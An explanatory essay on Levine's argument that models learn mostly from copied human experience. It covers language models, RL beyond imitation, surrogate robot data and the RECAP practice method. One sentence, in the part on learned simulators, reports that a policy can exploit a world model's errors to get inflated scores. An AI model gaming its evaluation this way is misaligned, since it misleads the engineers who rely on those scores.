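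Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theorem about ordinary text. They assume that human-interpretable concepts c, such as a topic or a mood, generate the words x. Under some further conditions, including that the words nearly determine the concepts, the representation f(x) that a model learns from next-token prediction is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

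Here p(c | x) is the probability of each possible combination of concepts given the text so far, and A and b are fixed. Suppose "she rinsed the cup and put it in the" has only two possible topics, washing up with probability 0.9 and packing with probability 0.1. The model's internal numbers would then be a fixed linear mixture of log 0.9 and log 0.1. This would explain why researchers can often find a concept inside a language model with a simple linear readout.

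Liu and colleagues' theorem gives some support to both sides. They assume that a set of concepts lies behind the words, and show that next-token prediction recovers those concepts. But if the writers all believed that heavy cups fall faster than light ones, a model could recover that belief perfectly and still be wrong about cups. The theorem is therefore compatible with Levine's claim that language models copy human representations.

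If text models and image models ended up with the same representation despite learning from different data, that would be better evidence that they model the world itself. Researchers call this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, a more hopeful use of Plato than Levine's. According to *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026), the evidence for it is fragile. Earlier studies measured the agreement on about a thousand samples, and it falls substantially when the test includes millions. The remaining agreement is mostly coarse similarity in meaning.

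The reply is partly right. Good prediction does require a model of whatever produced the text. Sometimes that is the moon, as with a tide table, but more often it is a person, and then the best prediction includes the person's mistakes. Even a perfect world model wouldn't refute Levine, because his argument is about how the language model got it, which was by learning from records like the tide table that people could make only after observing the world.

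### Training beyond imitation

Levine had argued before the cave essay, in his 2023 post on offline RL and language models, that a system that starts by copying people can go beyond imitation. A model that imitates technical-support staff will give typical answers, whether or not they fix the problem. Levine instead proposes treating the conversation so far as the state, the next reply as the action and a solved problem as the reward. The customer's response is then part of the next state, and language models are good at predicting what people type. A model that copies human behaviour can therefore serve as a dynamics model in a conversation, because the human is the part of the world the system has to deal with.

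The method that Snell and colleagues tested keeps the language model but adjusts its probabilities:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

π₀ is the imitating model, Q(s, a) is the value of a reply, V(s) is the value of the situation, and β sets how far the values can override imitation. The method works token by token, but whole replies make a simpler example. Say the imitating model suggests "try restarting it" with a probability of 0.8 and "which light is flashing?" with 0.2. If the first is worth 0.1 less than the situation's value and the second 0.4 more, then with β = 4 their probabilities become about 0.35 and 0.65. The system now prefers the useful question, although staff seldom asked it.

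Developers have since applied RL on a large scale to tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer and the result serves as the reward. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, argues that RL is proving wrong the critics who called language models "glorified autocomplete". *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same technique to a video generator, using mazes and two other kinds of puzzle.

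Copying comes first because RL needs some of those attempts to succeed. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include at least one success about 15% of the time, which gives training something to reinforce. If its chance is one in a billion, all 16 will almost certainly fail and the model will learn nothing. A network that produced random characters would fail this way on almost any proof. Copying human text first makes early successes likely enough for RL to work.

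A model that starts by copying people can still go beyond what they have already worked out. For example, a program that checks proofs will accept a correct one even if nobody has written it before, and training will then reinforce the steps that led to it.

A new proof found in this way still wouldn't show where the model's first abilities came from. Language models can read and write mathematics because people had done so for centuries, as Levine's explanation would predict. The proof also wouldn't show that a model could learn about cups by handling them. A proof checker can judge any number of attempts quickly and with certainty, but a model handling cups in a kitchen would get no such feedback.

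Physical tasks are a harder test of how much a model can do with copied knowledge. The robotics blog evjang reports that language models can now perform some robot tasks without specific training, and that companies have begun to use them directly for robot manipulation. A model that picks up a cup this way has some usable knowledge of cups, though that knowledge may still come from other people's experience. A sharper test of Levine's argument is whether the model improves at holding cups after dropping one.

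## What kind of data should robots learn from?

A robot can learn from dropping cups only if it handles a great many of them, and each hour of practice requires a robot, a kitchen and usually an operator. In September 2025, Levine told Patel that Physical Intelligence had 10 to 100 times less data than the datasets used to train models that combine images and text. The comparison is rough because consecutive moments of robot experience are nearly the same.

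*Sporks of AGI* is about surrogate data, the cheaper alternatives to data from real robots: simulation, videos of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers that a person uses in place of the robot's hand. A simulator can run a thousand kitchens overnight. The newsletter Understanding AI describes startups that film people at work, and others that pay people to do chores in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move like robots. Levine argues that none of this can replace a robot's own experience.

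### The overlap argument

Videos of people can help a robot only with behaviour that works for both the person and the robot. If a robot with a two-fingered gripper learns from videos of people washing dishes, some of what it sees will be useless, since a person can hook three cups over the fingers of one hand and a gripper can't. The robot could also hold a plate under scalding water, which no video will show.

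The model also has to apply what it learned from hands to its gripper, and nothing in the training forces it to. If it can tell a hand from a gripper, it can learn one set of behaviors for the videos and another for the robot's recordings. Stronger models are better at telling them apart, so less of what they learn from the videos should carry over to the robot.

An engineer can try to hide the difference, for example by painting a robot arm over the person's or giving a simulator random colours. Levine calls this "lobotomizing" the model. Large models are valuable because they pick up subtle details. For example, the gleam that distinguishes a real cup from a simulated one may also show that the cup is wet.

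Levine still wants to supplement real data with surrogates. He told Patel that someone who watched recordings of various sports for a year, and only then learned they would be playing tennis, would have mostly wasted the year. Someone who knew about the tennis first would know what to look for. Similarly, a pilot learns a lot from a flight simulator because the aim is to fly a real aeroplane with hundreds of passengers. A model trained on simulated and real recordings together just has two things to master. Levine proposes training it well on the real task first, so that it can learn what is useful for that task from the other data.

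### How much real data is enough?

One reader called the essay a tautology, since it is self-evident that "the best thing to train on is the thing itself." The reader thought the real question was how much of it a learner needs, and argued that tennis players can get quite strong on drills before they face good opponents, so most of their skill comes from a surrogate. Levine says in the interview that nobody knows how much data a robot needs in total. He would rather ask how much it needs before it is useful enough to put to work, since it can then collect more data while it works.

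For one small task, the trade-off has numbers. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, had a robot arm push a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. A person controlled the arm for the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. Wei and colleagues then trained policies by imitation, with and without up to 2,000 simulated demonstrations:

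| Real demonstrations | Successes, real data only | Successes, best mixture with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | Slightly fewer, within the margin of error |

With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulation did about as much good as adding another 100 real ones. To see how far this goes, Wei and colleagues ran larger tests in which a second simulator, with different physics, played the part of the real world. Success levelled off as they added simulated demonstrations, and only more data from the stand-in for reality raised the ceiling. The error in the predicted movements followed roughly

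error ∝ S^(−0.285) · R^(−0.587)

where S is the number of simulated demonstrations and R the number of "real" ones. Doubling R cuts the error by a third, while doubling S cuts it by 18%, so it takes about four times as much simulation to match a doubling of real data. That can still be a bargain, because a working simulator produces demonstrations almost for free.

The same experiments test the overlap argument, with mixed results. Simple classifiers could detect from the policies' internal activity whether the input was simulated or real, with 100% accuracy at an early stage of processing and 74% to 93% accuracy just before the policy chose its action. When the researchers made the two simulators look identical but left their physics different, success fell. It recovered when they labeled each recording with the simulator it came from. Hiding the difference therefore weakened the model,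 as Levine expected.

But policies that could tell the domains apart still benefited from the simulated data. On the real table, a policy mostly followed the real demonstrations and used the simulated ones for positions that the real ones didn't cover. When the two simulators had the same physics, making them look identical helped. Hiding a difference between two domains seems to do harm when they require different actions, which is a narrower claim than Levine's.

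Another reader doubted that the overlap has to shrink, because simulators may improve as fast as models do. The reader was encouraged by how good generated images have become, but with the T-shaped block, matching the physics made the policy 15.5% better, while matching the looks made it slightly worse.

Levine's deeper reply is about where better physics would come from. He grants that an engineer who writes down equations gives the robot knowledge it didn't have. But he expects the best simulators to be models trained on real experience, which can contain only what they learned from that experience. Practising in one lets a robot rehearse and compare the results of different actions, though it adds no information about the world.

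That is true, but rehearsal can still add a lot of skill. A chess program starts with the complete rules and becomes strong by playing itself, whereas a kitchen robot lacks complete rules and may practise its simulator's mistakes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit errors in a learned world model to get inflated scores. It recommends using such models to screen actions and add to the data, but not to replace measurements of what physically happens.

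### Learning from people's hands

Several readers thought Levine had underrated human data. One argued that if future robots have dexterous hands, a person is more like them than a gripper is, and that human data is also cheap. Levine's company tested a version of this idea later the same year, using its *vision-language-action model* π0.5.

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It usually starts as a language model that can also process images, so it already contains some information about what cups are and where they go. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the breakthrough to Google's RT-2 in July 2023. Physical Intelligence adds a separate module, the action expert, because motor commands, unlike words, are continuous and frequent. Given an instruction to clean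 the kitchen, the model may first generate a smaller instruction, such as picking up a dish, which the action expert turns into movement.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated people as one more kind of robot. Workers wearing cameras recorded three to five hours of each task, and software reconstructed their hand movements. The team then trained π0.5 on equal parts of this data and robot recordings of the most similar task, without disguising the human hands. Each set of human videos showed something missing from the robot recordings, such as an unfamiliar home or eggs being sorted by colour.

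With the videos, the robot's success at tidying a spice rack in the new home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. It put 78% of eggs into the right carton, up from 57%, which was more or less random. The improvement was smallest for clearing unfamiliar objects from a table, where success rose from 53% to 63%.

These gains depended on robot pretraining, and versions with little or none of it did not benefit from the videos. The benefit appeared as the robot data became more varied, and it was largest when the data included other types of robot. The model's internal representations of human and robot scenes were separate in the weaker versions and converged in the stronger ones. The useful overlap therefore grew as the model improved, whereas the overlap argument implies that it should shrink.

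It fits much better with what Levine had told Patel in September, that a model which gets very good at using real data will be better at using everything else. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a model can distinguish a hand from a gripper and still represent what they have in common when picking up a cup. The overlap argument assumes that the first ability prevents the second, but it didn't in this case.

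Human data still had limits. On the table-clearing task, training on data from the target robot scored 65%, compared with 25% for human data. Because it's hard to judge from video how far open a hand is, the model also had to learn gripper timing from robot recordings alone. The human data came from staged demonstrations in which people tried to keep their hands in view, which made it very different from ordinary internet video.

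Hand-held grippers avoid some of these problems. The RAI Institute argues that if the person's gripper has the same shape and sensors as the robot's, no gap remains between the two. In simulation, *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) found that policies trained on such recordings reached 88.1% of the performance of policies trained on robot demonstrations, and that combining both kinds of data improved performance further. But the arm behind the gripper can still differ, so a person may reach around a tap in a way that the robot's elbow doesn't allow.

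The roboticist Eric Jang has changed his mind about how much robot data the field needs. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, used to believe that household robots would require millions of hours of remote-controlled operation in customers' homes. He now thinks that a model can learn general competence from other data and needs only a little from the robot it will control. His rough figures for what companies train on in 2026 are:

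- millions of hours of video from cameras that people wear
- hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers
- tens of thousands of hours of remote-controlled robots, often of several types
- a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the particular robot

If Jang is right, "supplement" is an odd word for surrogates, since they make up most of the data. Levine's claim that they can't replace robot experience still holds, because the mixture includes tens of thousands of hours of it, and Kareer and colleagues' results suggest that those hours make the rest usable. But most of those hours can come from other robots. Physical Intelligence has also reported an example, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Its later model π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. It had used the industrial arms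 before, but never for folding.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in 2025 for closing the data gap with conventional engineering. An engineered robot can be useful before anyone has the data for a general one, and it can collect data as it works. Waymo's taxis drive themselves in several American cities, with remote help from people in unfamiliar situations. Ambi Robotics' machines sort parcels, and people step in when they drop one, which happens a few times an hour. Levine wants the same cycle of work and data collection, but he and Goldberg differ over how to start it. Goldberg's approach has the advantage that its robots are already working, but a parcel sorter will collect very little data on handling other objects, such as cups.

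### Imitation first, then practice

*Sporks of AGI* calls for real data, but demonstrations have a weakness even when the data is real. As one reader pointed out, a model trained on remote-controlled robots learns to solve problems the way a person operating a robot would. Levine had said in lectures that RL is often better than imitation, and Patel asked him why his company's models were learning only by imitation.

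Levine answered that learning from experience takes far too long for a learner that knows nothing. Imitation supplies the prior knowledge, and RL improves on it, as with language models. His 2024 post, *The Promise of Generalist Robotic Policies*, is about the imitation stage, where one policy learns from recordings of many robots and tasks.

Broad training of this kind can produce behaviour that nobody planned. One of Physical Intelligence's robots accidentally took two T-shirts out of a bin and threw the second back because it was in the way. When staff dropped other things on the table, the robot put those back as well.

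The second stage arrived in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, which starts from a vision-language-action model that has trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. After further demonstrations of a particular task, the robot attempts it repeatedly. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may take over to correct a mistake. A separate network then learns a value function V, which estimates how much of the task remains, from −1 (the maximum length) to 0 (done). The method uses it to score each stretch of N steps:

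advantage = reward over the N steps + V(state afterwards) − V(state before)

Suppose the maximum is 1,000 steps and every step gives a reward of −0.001. A robot folding a shirt is halfway through, with a value of −0.5. It takes 50 steps, for a total reward of −0.05, and reaches a value of −0.4. The advantage is −0.05 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.05, so the robot got further than expected. If it had crumpled the shirt in those 50 steps and ended at a value of −0.52, the advantage would be −0.07.

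RECAP converts each of these scores to a label, "better" or "worse", and trains the model to reproduce all the recorded actions with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the label is always "better". The model can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them.

On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks on a professional machine for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. It also assembled cardboard boxes that a factory used for packaging.

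Much of this puts the 2021 proposal into practice. The robot learns from outcomes and reuses all its stored data, including its failures and the attempts of earlier policies. The method also avoids a problem that made offline RL fail on long tasks. V learns from how each recorded attempt ended, so it doesn't depend on a long chain of its own estimates. The drawback is that it measures how well the robot has been doing rather than how well it could do. Amin and colleagues accept that this is less than optimal because it is more reliable.

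*Physical AI* notes that alternating between practice and training also lets engineers run the robot after each round to check whether an improvement is real. Pure offline learning lacks this test. In 2021, Levine had hoped that robots could do much of their practice on recorded data.

But people still choose the tasks, judge the outcomes and step in when things go wrong, whereas the robot imagined in 2021 would have invented its own goals. Later robots may need this help. In a 2026 podcast interview with Automated, Levine described which experience is worth having by borrowing a term from child psychology, the "zone of proximal development", which means the tasks a learner can manage only with assistance. Most robots don't yet learn even this independently, since most robot learning still relies mainly on demonstrations, according to Levine's talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*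 from the same year.

The gains from RECAP came on the tasks the robot practised. If the 2021 argument is right, practice should also give a robot broader knowledge, so one that has spent 13 hours pouring coffee should know more about cups.
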